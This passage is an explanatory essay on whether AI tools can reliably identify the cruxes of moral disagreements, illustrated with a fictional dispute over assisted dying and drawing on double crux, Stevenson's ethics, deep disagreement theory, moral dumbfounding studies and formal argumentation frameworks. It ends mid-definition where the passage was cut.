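# Can AI systems reliably surface the cruxes of value disagreements?

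## What is a crux, and when is a disagreement about values?

A crux is a belief or priority that, if it changed, would change a person's conclusion. Two people can argue about abortion or eating meat for years without finding the crux, and many people could not identify it even in their own view. AI tools now try to find it for them by rewriting what each side has said as premises and a conclusion, then picking out the point that is a crux for either side. Whether anyone should trust the result depends on what would count as a correct answer.

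### Ana and Ben

Ana would legalise assisted dying for terminally ill adults. Ben would not. They are fictional, but the dispute is live in England and Wales, where a bill on the matter ran out of time after members of the House of Lords tabled hundreds of amendments, as Macdonald (2026), in *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*, recounts. It came back to the House of Commons in September 2026. Four arguments come up between Ana and Ben:

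- (a) Competent adults should decide how their lives end.
- (b) Vulnerable patients would come under pressure to die.
- (c) Safeguards reliably catch pressure.
- (d) Intentionally ending a life is wrong whatever the patient wants.

Ana opens with (a), which is close to the case campaigners make. Humanists UK's *Assisted dying* (2021) describes the issue as one of individual choice and dignity. Ben answers with (b). He could cite *"Assisted dying" and the psychiatric reality of death* (2026) by Wilson Jones, a psychiatrist with long experience of end-of-life care. Wilson Jones writes that a terminal diagnosis can bring depression and an overwhelming sense of being a burden, that these feelings can shift dramatically while the illness stays the same, and that estimates of major depression among terminally ill patients range from 25% to 77%. Ana replies with (c). In *UK End of Life Bill* (2026),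 Nugent, who supports the bill, writes that two doctors would assess each request at least seven days apart, a review panel would then look at the case, and a reflection period, normally 14 days, would follow. Ben also believes (d).

We still don't know what divides them, because Ben could say the same things whether his view rests on his fear for patients or on (d). If it rests entirely on that fear, good evidence for (c) would change his mind, but if it rests on (d), even the best possible safeguards wouldn't.

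### The double crux technique

The vocabulary comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that teaches reasoning skills in workshops. Duncan Sabien, then an instructor there, gave the public account of its technique for disagreements: Sabien (2017), in *Double Crux*, starts from a statement A that one person believes and the other denies. The two of them look for a second statement B with three properties. They disagree about B as well. The person who believes A would give it up on learning that B is false. The person who denies A would accept it on learning that B is true. B is then a double crux, a point on which two people differ and which is a crux for both. In symbols, the pair now share two conditionals:

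B → A and ¬B → ¬A

So if these two people come to agree about B, they will also agree about A, and they can stop arguing about A and look into B instead. If A is "middle school students should wear uniforms", B might be "uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another". Sabien counts finding B as progress even before anyone has settled whether B is true.

A restatement of A would also satisfy the conditionals, so they don't guarantee that B is worth finding. One commenter on a later guide to the technique reports trying it on whether advertising is bad on balance and arriving at a double crux about how bad the bad parts of advertising are, which was the original dispute. To guard against this, Sabien asks that B be more concrete than A and closer to something people can observe, and that the search continue to a C and a D if it isn't.

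The procedure has five steps. First, the pair find a disagreement, which may only be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%. Second, they make it precise by defining terms and choosing a specific case. "Assisted dying should be legal" is too vague, but Ana and Ben can both picture "Parliament should pass this bill, with these two assessments and this panel". Third, they look for cruxes, either by listing their own separately and comparing them, or by working aloud, with each saying what would make them stop believing their position. Fourth, they "resonate" with any candidate they find, which means spending some time imagining each side of it to be true and watching for unspoken hesitation. Ben might say "if the safeguards worked, I'd back the bill" and notice at once that he wouldn't. Finally, they repeat the procedure, usually on B.

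*The Basic Double Crux pattern*, by Eli Tyre, gives four questions a facilitator can use to search for a double crux, illustrated with a deliberately silly disagreement about whether tea causes cancer. For Ana and Ben, the questions would be: (1) Has the facilitator understood Ben's point, that patients would come under pressure? (2) If patients would not come under pressure, would Ben accept the law? (3) Does Ana think they would? (4) If they would, would Ana drop her support? If the answers are yes, yes, no and yes, the facilitator has found a double crux. Tyre warns that one of the answers is quite likely to be different, and that each question can take fifteen minutes.

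Definitions differ on how strictly to read "would change." In the 2017 account, B being false has to be sufficient for giving up A. In Sabien's version for CFAR's handbook, B only needs the potential to change someone's mind, which is a much easier standard to meet. The definition on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, limits cruxes to *facts*, such as whether there are crocodiles in a lake where two people are thinking of swimming. That would rule out (d). A definition fit for moral disputes has to include priorities too, and has to require an actual change of conclusion, because nearly any reason has some potential to change somebody's mind.

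Sabien acknowledges that the technique "has yet to receive formal study". It sets a clear goal but doesn't show that people usually reach it. Some critics doubt that every dispute has a crux.

### Cruxes and supporting reasons

Most of the reasons people give are not cruxes. A supporting reason adds to someone's confidence, but they would still hold the conclusion without it. Sabien describes debaters who hide their true crux in a list of eleven supporting points so that their opponent wastes time rebutting the other ten. People also offer reasons that aren't cruxes without meaning to mislead. A facilitator in the comments under Tyre's post recalls asking someone sympathetic to the Black Lives Matter protests whether that sympathy would fade if the movement's leaders were wrong about how to bring about social change. The person's strategic reason was sincere, but after some evasion they answered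 no. They also saw the protests as an expression of pain, and thought it wrong to tell people to suppress that.

The same thing can happen with many reasons at once. Sabien mentions people who have something like eight "co-cruxes", any five of which are sufficient. Giving up one would leave seven, so no single reason passes the test. They would have to give up four before their conclusion changed. Ben may be a smaller case of this. If (b) and (d) would each be enough on its own to make him oppose the bill, he would change his mind only if he gave up both. Neither is a crux by itself, so asking him about his reasons one at a time would not find a crux.

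A belief can also pass the "would it change your mind?" test without having been the person's reason for their position. Another commenter under Tyre's post distinguishes three cases. Y may have led someone to believe X, X may have led them to believe Y, or some third thing may have led them to both. In each case, learning that Y is false could shake their belief in X. Suppose Ana trusts the safeguards because she already favours legalisation and reads mostly people who agree with her. Proof that the safeguards fail might well unsettle her by making her doubt those people in general. But her trust in the safeguards would still not be what led her to favour legalisation.

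### Premises, stated and unstated

People leave a great deal out when they argue, and a reason has to be written down before anyone can test it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* explains that, for logicians, an argument consists of premises, a conclusion and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. A premise is a statement offered as a reason for a conclusion. Argument reconstruction means rewriting what a person said so that the premises, inferences and conclusion are all explicit.

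The encyclopedia does this with a newspaper opinion piece attacking conservative opposition to embryo research. Its premises are that abortions are happening anyway and that scientists could save lives with embryos that otherwise go in the garbage. Its conclusion is that the opposition is shortsighted and stubborn. An opponent could grant both premises and still reject the conclusion, because the argument also needs an implicit premise, one it does not state, that it is acceptable to experiment on an embryo if someone would otherwise throw it away. An opponent on moral grounds would dispute this premise rather than the two stated ones.

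An analyst filling such gaps has to choose which premise to add. A logic page from Lander University gives the example "Mary does well because she pays attention". Adding "all attentive people do well" makes the argument valid, but that premise is plainly false. Adding "many attentive people do well" makes the argument reasonable, though its conclusion is then only probable. The principle of charity favors the second premise, since an analyst should prefer the reading on which the speaker makes sense. But as Govier points out in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, the wish to be fair to people can lead an analyst to rework their argument.

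Ben says the law should stay as it is because vulnerable patients would come under pressure. His argument relies on a premise he didn't state, which could be "no law is acceptable if even one patient dies under pressure because of it" or "no law is acceptable if it does more harm through pressure than good through choice". If he holds the absolute premise, it matters whether safeguards catch every case. If he holds the balancing premise, it matters how many cases they miss and how heavily he weighs a missed case against refusing a dying person's settled wish.

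### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

It is not obvious that evidence can settle how heavily to count something. The American philosopher Charles L. Stevenson built a theory of ethics around the difference between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude, which he explains in a 1941 essay reprinted in *Facts and Values* (Stevenson, 1963). Two people disagree *in belief* when their beliefs cannot both be true and neither is content to leave it at that, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. They disagree *in attitude* when one favours something that the other disfavours or favours less, so that both cannot be satisfied, and again neither will let it rest. An example is two friends who want to dine together but cannot agree on a restaurant.

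The subject of a dispute does not show whether people disagree in belief or in attitude. If two people differ over whether most voters will favour a tax, they are talking about attitudes but disagreeing in belief. Likewise, Ana and Ben could argue about how many dying patients want the option of an assisted death, and a good survey would settle their disagreement.

Stevenson's main example is a wage dispute. The union wants higher pay and the company doesn't, which is a disagreement in attitude. They may also disagree in belief about how much the cost of living has risen, or what the company can afford. Stevenson thought that typical ethical arguments mix the two, and that the disagreement in attitude determines which facts are relevant and when the argument is over. If the company remarks that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call that true but irrelevant, because it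 is unlikely to change anyone's attitude. The argument ends if the company agrees to the raise, even if the two sides still differ about living costs, but it stays open if they agree about every fact and the company still refuses. Stevenson's idea of relevance is very close to the idea of a crux, because a factual belief is relevant to the extent that changing it would be likely to change someone's attitude.

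Disagreements often mix belief and attitude because attitudes often depend on beliefs. A child stops wanting to touch a live coal once they believe that it burns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of people who take opposing sides on the death penalty partly because they expect different effects from it. Other disagreements are more purely about attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes a case in which a boy accepts everything his mother says about the dangers of football and still wants to play.

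Stevenson and Sabien disagree about whether differing beliefs must underlie a disagreement. Sabien reasons that if two people are moral, intelligent and capable of mature reasoning, they must hold different underlying beliefs, since otherwise they would already agree. Stevenson thought it possible that two people could share every belief, make no error, overlook no evidence, and still want different things because of temperament, early training or social position. He declined to say how likely that was. Philosophers call a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in ideal circumstances. They still don't know how common radical disagreement is, and the encyclopedia's survey of the evidence suggests that confident estimates may be premature.

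A value disagreement is one that would remain, at least in part, if both sides agreed on all the relevant facts. "Facts" here means non-moral facts. Otherwise, no disagreement would fit the definition for anyone who thinks there are also moral facts. The definition leaves open whether Stevenson was right that moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes. A moral realist would say that (d) is a belief, true or false like any other. Stevenson and the realist can both accept that no study of hospices will settle the disagreement over (d).

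In the example, (b) and (c) are claims about what would happen, while (a) and (d) are about what matters. But even the factual claims can lead to a disagreement about values. Suppose Ana and Ben agreed that the safeguards would miss exactly three patients in every thousand. Ana might find that tolerable because of what the other 997 gain, while Ben might find it monstrous.

### Five tests of reliability

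A tool that reads what Ana and Ben have said and reports a crux can fail in several independent ways, so a single accuracy score is not enough to evaluate it. Five tests cover the main failures.

1. The crux should be faithful to what each person holds. If Ben does not believe that one death under pressure is too many, a report that rests on that premise is about somebody else.

2. It should change the person's conclusion if it changed. The direct check is to ask Ben to suppose that the safeguards work perfectly, and then ask for his verdict again. A claim can be faithful and still fail here, as (b) does if Ben sincerely believes it and would oppose the bill without it.

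3. No important crux should be missing. If (c) and (d) both matter to Ben and the tool reports only (c), the pair may go off and spend months on evidence about safeguards that could never have been enough.

4. Repeated runs should agree. A language model can produce different reasoning each time someone puts the same question to it, and Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, found with models forecasting events that a single run typically misses many of the cruxes that turn up when one compares many. Agreement alone proves little, since a tool can make the same mistake every time.

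5. The tool should favour neither side. If it names (c) as *the* crux, the dispute looks like one that good evidence about safeguards would close, and Ben's continued refusal looks like stubbornness. If it names (d), Ben looks immovable from the start, and his worry about frightened and depressed patients, which Ana might have been able to do something about, drops out of the conversation.

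## Do value disagreements have cruxes that can be found?

All five tests assume that Ana and Ben have a crux for the tool to find, but there may not be one. They might give slightly different weights to many considerations, so that no single claim divides them. They might share too few assumptions to make progress by arguing. Or the reasons they offer might have little to do with how they reached their verdicts. A tool built to name a crux will probably name one anyway, so it matters whether anyone could tell that the crux isn't real.

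### Many small considerations

One critic of double crux argues that reasonable people's views on hard questions usually rest on a balance of many considerations, so losing any one of them changes little. An atheist who stopped thinking that the existence of evil counts against God would probably remain an atheist for other reasons. If few people have a single crux, even fewer pairs of people will share one.

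Some invented numbers show how this could happen to Ana and Ben. Suppose for now that they agree about everything the law would do, and that Ben does not believe (d), that ending a life is always wrong. Each adds up what matters to them and supports the law if the total is above zero.

| Consideration | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' choice | +4 | +3 |
| Relief of suffering | +3 | +2 |
| Pressure on vulnerable patients | −3 | −4 |
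| Loss of trust in doctors | −2 | −3 |
| Total | +2 | −2 |

Ana and Ben differ by one point on every line. If Ben adopted Ana's weight for pressure, his total would rise to −1 and he would still oppose the law. The same is true of every other line, and he would have to adopt her weights on three of the four lines to support the law. Ben does have cruxes. For example, if he learned that no patient would come under pressure, his total would be +2 and he would support the law. But Ana also believes that some patients would come under pressure, so they don't disagree about this and it can't be a double crux.

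A weight can itself be a crux. Ana would change her mind if she weighed pressure at more than 5, and Ben would change his if he weighed it at less than 2. But they weigh it at 3 and 4, so neither would change their mind by adopting the other's weight. If Ben shared Ana's other weights and put pressure at 6, that one weight would be a double crux. When the difference is spread across several weights, the only claim that flips both verdicts is something like "the harms of this law outweigh its benefits", which restates the original dispute.

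Instructors at CFAR have a better reply. They find that many reasons often depend on one background assumption that neither person has thought to mention. One instructor's toy example is someone who believes that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, based on textbooks, school experiments and scientific authority. If they learn that they are standing on the Moon, all of that evidence becomes irrelevant. The same instructor describes a lightly fictionalised conversation with someone who accepted all the evidence about the damage from climate change but saw no point in cutting emissions. It turned out that they expected the damage to be so bad that only geoengineering would help. Once Ben has (d) back, it may be this kind of assumption for him, because someone who believes (d) has little use for the table.

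Other defenders use a looser definition of a crux. They point out that even a person with twelve reasons can ask which one affects their confidence most. The critic agrees that this is a good question but denies that the answer is a crux, because every consideration would be a crux if any shift in confidence counted as a change of mind. The critic is right under the stricter definition, which requires a change of conclusion.

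The critic also derives a check that a tool could run. Let B be Ben's view that the law is wrong, and C a supposed crux for it. If giving up C would make him give up B, then B implies C, and he cannot consistently be more confident of B than of C:

¬C → ¬B, so B → C, so P(B) ≤ P(C)

Suppose Ben is 90% sure the law is wrong but only 60% sure the safeguards would fail. He thinks there is a 40% chance they would work, in which case he says he would support the law. So he should be at most 60% sure the law is wrong. Either he is overconfident or the failure of the safeguards is not his crux. The critic offered to bet that more than a quarter of the cruxes that people trained in the technique give for their own beliefs would have the same problem.

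At CFAR workshops, instructors asked pairs to pick a disagreement and gave them about 20 minutes to look for a double crux. CFAR found that 49% of 124 participants reported finding one. That is much higher than the critic's argument would suggest, but participants judged their own success, and many had paid a good deal to attend. They also chose their own topics, which didn't have to be moral questions. The instructor with the Moon example thinks double crux works best when two people with similar goals are deciding what to do, and people in a value disagreement often don't have similar goals.

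### Do people's general values predict their disagreements?

If people disagree because they weigh values differently, a tool might infer each person's value ranking from their past writing and predict where they will disagree. Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) tested this on Reddit in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* They started with pairs of posts from forums about Brexit, climate change, Black Lives Matter, the Democrats and the Republicans, which annotators had labelled as agreeing or disagreeing. They then gathered 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 of the users and had a language model mark which of ten basic values, such as security or self-direction, each comment touched on. On test data, the model had an F1 score of 0.79. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of the correct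 labels it found. A user's value profile was the share of their value mentions that went to each value.

If differences in values lead to disagreement, people who disagree should have less similar value profiles than people who agree. The researchers ran 100 tests of this, combining the five forums with four measures of similarity and five minimum amounts of value-related posting. For each test they calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how far the data should shift the odds from one hypothesis to another, and they took anything above 3 as evidence for the link. Only six tests met this threshold, and most of the 100 favoured no link. Five of the six came from the Black Lives Matter forum, where profiles varied most, but they are weaker evidence than five independent results because they apply different measures to the same users. The sixth came from the Brexit forum, which had so few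 users that the researchers doubt the result.

They then replaced one profile in each pair with a questionnaire. Twenty-six people reported their own values and gave 572 judgments on 22 posts. Two tests supported the link, and most were inconclusive. So poor profiles may explain at least some of the earlier negative results. The profiles could be wrong because van der Meer and colleagues trained their model to detect whether a value was relevant to a text, not whether the writer was for or against it. Someone who often mocks other people's obsession with security would appear to value security.

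I don't expect even perfect profiles to settle much about Ana and Ben, because they could rank choice and protection the same way in general and still disagree about dying patients.

 

When Van der Meer and colleagues read individual exchanges, they similarly found that people often disagreed about a particular decision, and a general profile doesn't determine someone's view on that. To learn how Ben weighs pressure against choice in this bill, a tool should ask him about the bill itself.

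### Missing common ground

Ana and Ben's table at least has the same four lines in both columns. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (first published in 1985), Fogelin (2005) considers people who share less than that. He begins with two people planning their errands. One wants to pick up the fish last. The other wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream won't melt. They can argue because they both know the roads and both prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream. Fogelin calls an argument "normal" when the people arguing broadly share beliefs and preferences, and also share procedures for settling disputes.

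A deep disagreement comes from a clash between what Fogelin calls framework propositions, the background commitments people rely on when they give reasons. Two people can agree about when a fetus has a heartbeat, when it has brain waves and when it could survive outside the womb, and even that human life is sacred, but still disagree about abortion because they differ on the moral status of the fetus. Fogelin's other example is affirmative action quotas. Opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that one social group can have a claim against another. Both sides could accept all the history and statistics and still disagree. Fogelin concludes that argument cannot resolve such disagreements, because it depends on common ground that the two sides lack.

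Fogelin anticipates the suggestion that people should surface their framework propositions and discuss them directly, which is roughly what a crux-finding tool is meant to help them do. He replies that they would find "a whole system of mutually supporting propositions", along with models and ways of acting, rather than isolated propositions. For example, the belief that a fetus is a person may belong to a religious tradition that rests on revelation and faith.

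This argument is mainly about whether people can *resolve* a disagreement, and a tool only has to locate it. Fogelin locates the dispute over quotas in two short sentences. But if he is right about systems of belief, cruxes are harder to check. Suppose (d) is part of Ben's religion. He may be unable to imagine that (d) is false and everything else is the same, because he cannot give up (d) without changing much of what he believes about God, medicine and suffering. If asked to try, he might honestly answer that he has no idea what he would think about the bill.

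In the best-known reply to Fogelin, *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, Feldman argues that both sides can rationally suspend judgment. If neither has a good argument for their own framework over the other's, both should give theirs up, and then they no longer disagree. Feldman grants that this leaves the issue itself open. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, considers this a weak form of resolution. If Ana gives up "the law is right" and Ben gives up "the law is wrong", they agree only that the law is either right or not. Henderson would call their argument productive only if it increased their common ground. Suspending judgment also isn't neutral in practice. If everyone in Parliament did it, the present ban would stay, as Ben wanted.

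Henderson surveys other critics who think people can argue with less common ground than Fogelin requires. Dana Phillips holds that a shared commitment to the rules of arguing is enough, and Andrew Lugg points out that people can win each other over by revealing strengths in their own view and weaknesses in the other. Scott Aikin sees progress in working out how the commitments on each side connect, even if nobody changes their mind. A good argument map, a diagram of claims joined by support and attack links, could help with that.

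There is also a dispute about whether deep disagreements are a separate kind. *On the rational resolution of (deep) disagreements* argues that all real disagreements are deep, and that the apparently shallow ones are misunderstandings. Björkholm (2025), in *Deep moral disagreements and defective contexts*, says their key characteristic is that every attempt to resolve them uncovers a new point of disagreement. If Björkholm is right, a tool could keep finding deeper cruxes for as long as its users were willing to continue, and the one it reported would depend partly on where it stopped.

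### Radical moral disagreement

Philosophers' examples tend to feature calm people with plenty of time. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, wanted a description that also fits disputes as people live through them. They use "radical" more broadly than the philosophers who mean only that a disagreement would persist in ideal circumstances, and list seven typical features:

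- Collision: incompatible views meet, usually where everyone has to live under one policy.
- Intransigence: the disagreement survives good conditions for resolving it, and often survives a vote or a new law.
- Intensity: people react with strong emotion, often because their identity is at stake.
- Polarisation: views drift towards two opposed camps.
- Censure: one or both sides treat the other's view as illegitimate and try to keep it out of public discussion.
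- Social disruption: the conflict spreads through communities or whole societies.
- Contested epistemologies: people disagree about what counts as evidence and whom to trust.

A dispute need not have all seven, and most of them come in degrees. The topic need not be weighty either. Lyreskog and colleagues suggest that even the war in *Gulliver's Travels* over which end of an egg to break could become a radical disagreement if eggs came to stand for tradition or autonomy.

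Several of these features affect whether people will reveal a crux more than whether they have one. If Ben's friends would see any sympathy for the bill as a betrayal, he may refuse to say what would change his mind, or avoid thinking about it. Contested epistemologies can keep research from settling even a crux that looks factual, such as argument (c), that safeguards reliably catch pressure. If Ben distrusts the doctors and officials who would write the reports, no report will persuade him, and it would be more useful to tell Ana whose evidence he would accept.

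Lyreskog and colleagues still recommend picking out the factual claims in a dispute, since more research may help with some of them. They warn that predictions can be impossible to settle in practice, and that science can't determine how to weigh liberty against well-being. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, build on this account in designing an AI tool called CONSIDER. They argue that such a tool should help people clarify their values and not aim to make them converge, because coherent moral frameworks can support opposite positions. Neither group estimates how many real disputes are like this.

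### Reasons that come after the verdict

So far, we have assumed that Ana and Ben know roughly why they hold their views. But according to the social intuitionist model, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt published in 2001, quick feelings such as disgust produce most moral judgments, and reasoning mainly serves to justify them afterwards. If the model is right, a tool that reconstructed Ben's argument might be reconstructing a justification he came up with after making up his mind.

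The famous evidence comes from an unpublished study, described in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, that Haidt and two colleagues ran with undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Students judged three stories. The researchers expected them to reason about the Heinz dilemma, which is about stealing to save a loved one's life. The other two stories involved incest and cannibalism. The students were also asked to drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and to sign away their soul after death. In these four cases, the researchers expected strong reactions that people could not explain.

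In the incest story, which *Stranger than Fiction* quotes, a brother and sister called Julie and Mark decide to have sex once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When students objected that a child might have deformities, the experimenter reminded them of the contraception. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* recounts that the experimenter kept answering objections until the students ran out of reasons. The share who said that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20% at the start to only 32% by the end. Haidt called this persistence without reasons "moral dumbfounding". In a later study, he and Fredrik Bjorklund gave half the subjects a distracting task, which made them more dumbfounded but didn't change their verdicts, as one would expect if reasoning wasn't producing the verdicts.

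The interview closely resembles a search for cruxes. The experimenter took each reason in turn, asked the student to suppose that it didn't apply, and checked whether the student's verdict changed. The main criticism of the interview therefore matters for any tool that asks people the same kind of question. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that the students lacked reasons. A student may not believe the story's claim that the siblings came to no harm. A student may also think that incest is wrong even when it harms nobody, which is a reason whether or not the experimenter accepts it. In their own data, Royzman and colleagues identified 14 people who had no supporting reason, and only three of them disapproved.

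However, *Just wrong?* (2023) reports three studies that used standardised materials and still found dumbfounding in a Chinese sample, an Indian sample and a mixed sample mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. The paper presents this as a challenge to the view that people reach their judgments by applying moral principles. Part of the dispute is over what counts as a reason. If Ben says that killing is just wrong and can offer nothing further, one psychologist might call him dumbfounded and another might say that he has stated his principle. The second description is more useful for finding a crux, because his statement is (d) and may well be what his verdict depends on.

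It is also unclear how far a result about incest carries over to assisted dying. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that people are dumbfounded about taboos because they hardly ever discuss them. A Scottish Parliament committee, for example, dismissed a petition to legalise incest without discussion. People who argue about a topic learn the reasons for and against it, and Ana and Ben have had years of practice. This should make them less likely to fall silent, though not necessarily better at knowing which of their reasons matter.

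There is some evidence that reasons affect moral verdicts. PsyPost's *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, in which some people thought about their reasons before judging a dilemma and others relied on their intuitions. In all three, those who thought about reasons were more sensitive to moral norms, which meant opposing actions that caused harm and supporting actions that prevented it. But an average difference between groups doesn't show whether the reason a particular person gives is the one that moves them.

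### What a tool can still report

If many small differences in weight divide Ana and Ben, a tool should report that they have no double crux and list the considerations that would move each of them most. The critic of double crux describes skilled philosophers doing something like this in conversation. Each offers their strongest considerations, they rank them by how much their confidence depends on each one, and they work down the list until another topic looks more promising. With the numbers in the table, a tool could also show Ben that he would have to adopt Ana's weights on three lines before he changed sides. Real people don't have such numbers ready, so the tool would have to estimate them by asking about specific cases, such as how many deaths under pressure would be too many.

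When two moral frameworks conflict, a tool can point out the conflict and then look for a narrower question to discuss. The same philosophers know that moral theory is often the double crux when a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, argues about euthanasia with a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong regardless. They also know that neither is likely to convert the other quickly, so they discuss something less fixed. Ben may never give up (d), but he could still agree with Ana about what a review panel should ask a frightened patient if the bill passes.

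If Ben's verdict stays the same whichever reason he sets aside, the tool should first ask whether he believed what it told him to suppose. Someone who thinks the safeguards could never work may say "I'd oppose the bill even if the safeguards worked" without having pictured them working. If Ben did believe it, the tool should report that his verdict didn't change, without inventing a hidden premise to explain why.

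## How can formal argumentation show where two positions part?

One way to test a crux is to ask Ben what he would think of the bill if the safeguards worked. If someone has already written down the arguments and how they conflict, we can also calculate the answer. Researchers in formal argumentation, a field between logic and AI, study how to do this. Their methods can't show whether Ben really holds those arguments, but they can show exactly which changes to a given set of arguments would reverse his verdict.

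### Arguments and attacks

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave the definition that most of the field builds on. An argumentation framework is a pair

AF = (AR, attacks)

where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" records which argument attacks which. Dung deliberately ignores what the arguments contain. His guiding idea is that whoever has the last word wins.

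For Ana and Ben, read (a) as the case for the law, so that anyone who accepts (a) supports the bill. Argument (b), about pressure on patients, attacks (a). Argument (c), about safeguards, attacks (b):

(c) → (b) → (a)

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another, so {a, c} is conflict-free and {a, b} is not. A set *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument, as {c} defends argument a. A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. The set {a} is not admissible because it does not attack argument b, which attacks a, but {a, c} is admissible because c attacks b.

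A semantics is a rule that says which sets of arguments someone can accept together. These are the main ones:

- **Grounded:** start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add whatever they defend, and repeat until there is nothing to add. Here that means taking (c), then (a), and stopping at {a, c}.
- **Preferred:** take an admissible set that nobody could enlarge without making it inadmissible. Here the only one is again {a, c}.
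- **Stable:** take a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. {a, c} qualifies because (c) attacks (b).

The rules can disagree when arguments attack each other in a circle. In Dung's example, the fact that Richard Nixon was a Quaker suggests that he was a pacifist, while the fact that he was a Republican suggests that he was not. Each argument attacks the other. The grounded rule accepts neither, because both are under attack. The preferred and stable rules each allow two positions, one for each argument. If a framework's only argument attacks itself, the preferred rule gives the empty set, and there is no stable set.

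When a rule allows several positions, a *sceptical* reasoner accepts only the arguments in all of them, while a *credulous* reasoner accepts any argument in at least one.

### Adding a value ranking

Suppose Ana stops trusting the safeguards and gives up (c). In Dung's framework, (b) then defeats (a), and she has to oppose the bill. The framework cannot represent a view many people would hold, that the law is right even though some patients will come under pressure.

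In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon (2003) attaches a value to each argument. In his example, some people want higher taxes for the sake of equality, and others want lower taxes for the sake of enterprise. Each side can accept that the other's policy would work as intended and that equality and enterprise are both good, but still disagree because they rank the two values differently.

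In his version an attack can fail:

x defeats y for a person ⇔ x attacks y, and the person does not rank y's value above x's

If the two arguments have the same value, or the person has no preference between their values, the attack succeeds. One can then delete the failed attacks and apply Dung's rules to the rest. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if it survives under every ranking of values and *subjectively acceptable* if it survives under at least one.

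Suppose argument (a) promotes autonomy and argument (b) promotes protection. Ana ranks autonomy above protection, and Ben does the reverse. Argument (c) is a factual claim, and Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that everyone must rank highest, because preferring a value to a fact would be wishful thinking. So anyone who believes (c) must accept that it defeats (b), however much they care about protection.

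People can still disagree about whether (c) is true. Bench-Capon represents this with two factual arguments that attack each other, and lets the listener choose which to believe. For Ana and Ben it is simpler to leave (c) out of the framework of anyone who rejects it. Argument (a) can then survive in two ways. Either (c) removes (b), or (b) stays but fails to defeat (a):

accept (a) ⇔ (c) or autonomy ≻ protection

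where ≻ means "ranks above". That gives four possible positions:

| Position | Supports the law? | Single changes that would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects (c), autonomy first | Yes | The ranking |
| Rejects (c), protection first | No | (c), or the ranking |
| Accepts (c), autonomy first | Yes | None |
| Accepts (c), protection first | Yes | (c) |

If Ana and Ben both reject (c), they are in the top two rows. The ranking is a double crux, because they differ on it and either would switch sides by adopting the other's ranking. But (c) is a crux only for Ben. Good evidence for the safeguards would lead him to support the law, which Ana would support with or without that evidence.

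In the original story, though, Ana believes the safeguards work, which puts her in the third row. She now has two independent reasons for her conclusion. Autonomy would still support it if she learned that the safeguards fail, and the safeguards would still support it if she came to put protection first. Because neither change alone would change her mind, she and Ben have no double crux, even though they disagree about both (c) and the ranking and Ben would change his mind over either.

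A tool that tested Ana's reasons one at a time would find none that changed her position, and might wrongly indicate that her reasons didn't affect it. To detect their effect, the tool would have to prompt her to suppose both that the safeguards fail and that protection matters more.

### Adding Ben's other argument

So far Ben has argued only from pressure on patients. He also believes (d), that intentionally ending a life is wrong whatever the patient wants. Let (d) attack (a) and promote a third value, the sanctity of life. Now (a) has to survive both attacks:

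accept (a) ⇔ [(c) or autonomy ≻ protection] and [not (d) or autonomy ≻ sanctity]

Argument (c) is no longer a crux for Ben, because he has two independent reasons to oppose the law, just as Ana had two to support it. Accepting (c) would answer his worry about pressure, but (d) would still defeat (a).

The new argument changed Ben's cruxes without changing his views on safeguards. Bench-Capon discusses a moral case from the legal literature where a new argument has a stranger effect. Hal, who is diabetic, loses his insulin by accident and takes some from Carla's house while she is out. His defence is that his life was at stake. The objection is that he violated Carla's property rights, and the reply is that he can respect those rights by compensating her. So far, Hal was justified whether one ranks life or property first.

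The next argument is that Hal has no duty to compensate Carla. If he were too poor to pay, he should still be allowed to take the insulin, since nobody should die of poverty, so he need not pay even if he can. People who put life first will now drop the duty to pay, and people who put property first will keep it. Both groups still think Hal was justified, the first because saving a life outweighs the property objection and the second because compensation answers it. How people rank life and property is therefore a crux for whether Hal owes Carla money, but not for whether he was right to take the insulin. A tool that reported this difference in values as the crux would be correct only about compensation.

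Finally, someone objects that Hal put Carla's life in danger, and someone else replies that proper compensation would remove the danger. Hal's defence is about saving a life, but now only people who put property first can defend him, because people who put life first have already given up the compensation that would answer the objection. Learning that Carla had plenty of insulin would settle the matter in Hal's favour under either ranking. A single missing argument can therefore change which ranking supports a conclusion, which is one reason errors in reconstructing the arguments matter.

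### A formal definition of a crux

The examples suggest a definition. Write a person's position as s = (K, ≻), where K is the set of premises they accept and ≻ is their value ranking. Let V(s) be their verdict. A change either adds or removes one premise, or reverses the order of two values. A set of changes Δ is a *crux set* if it reverses the verdict and no smaller part of it would:

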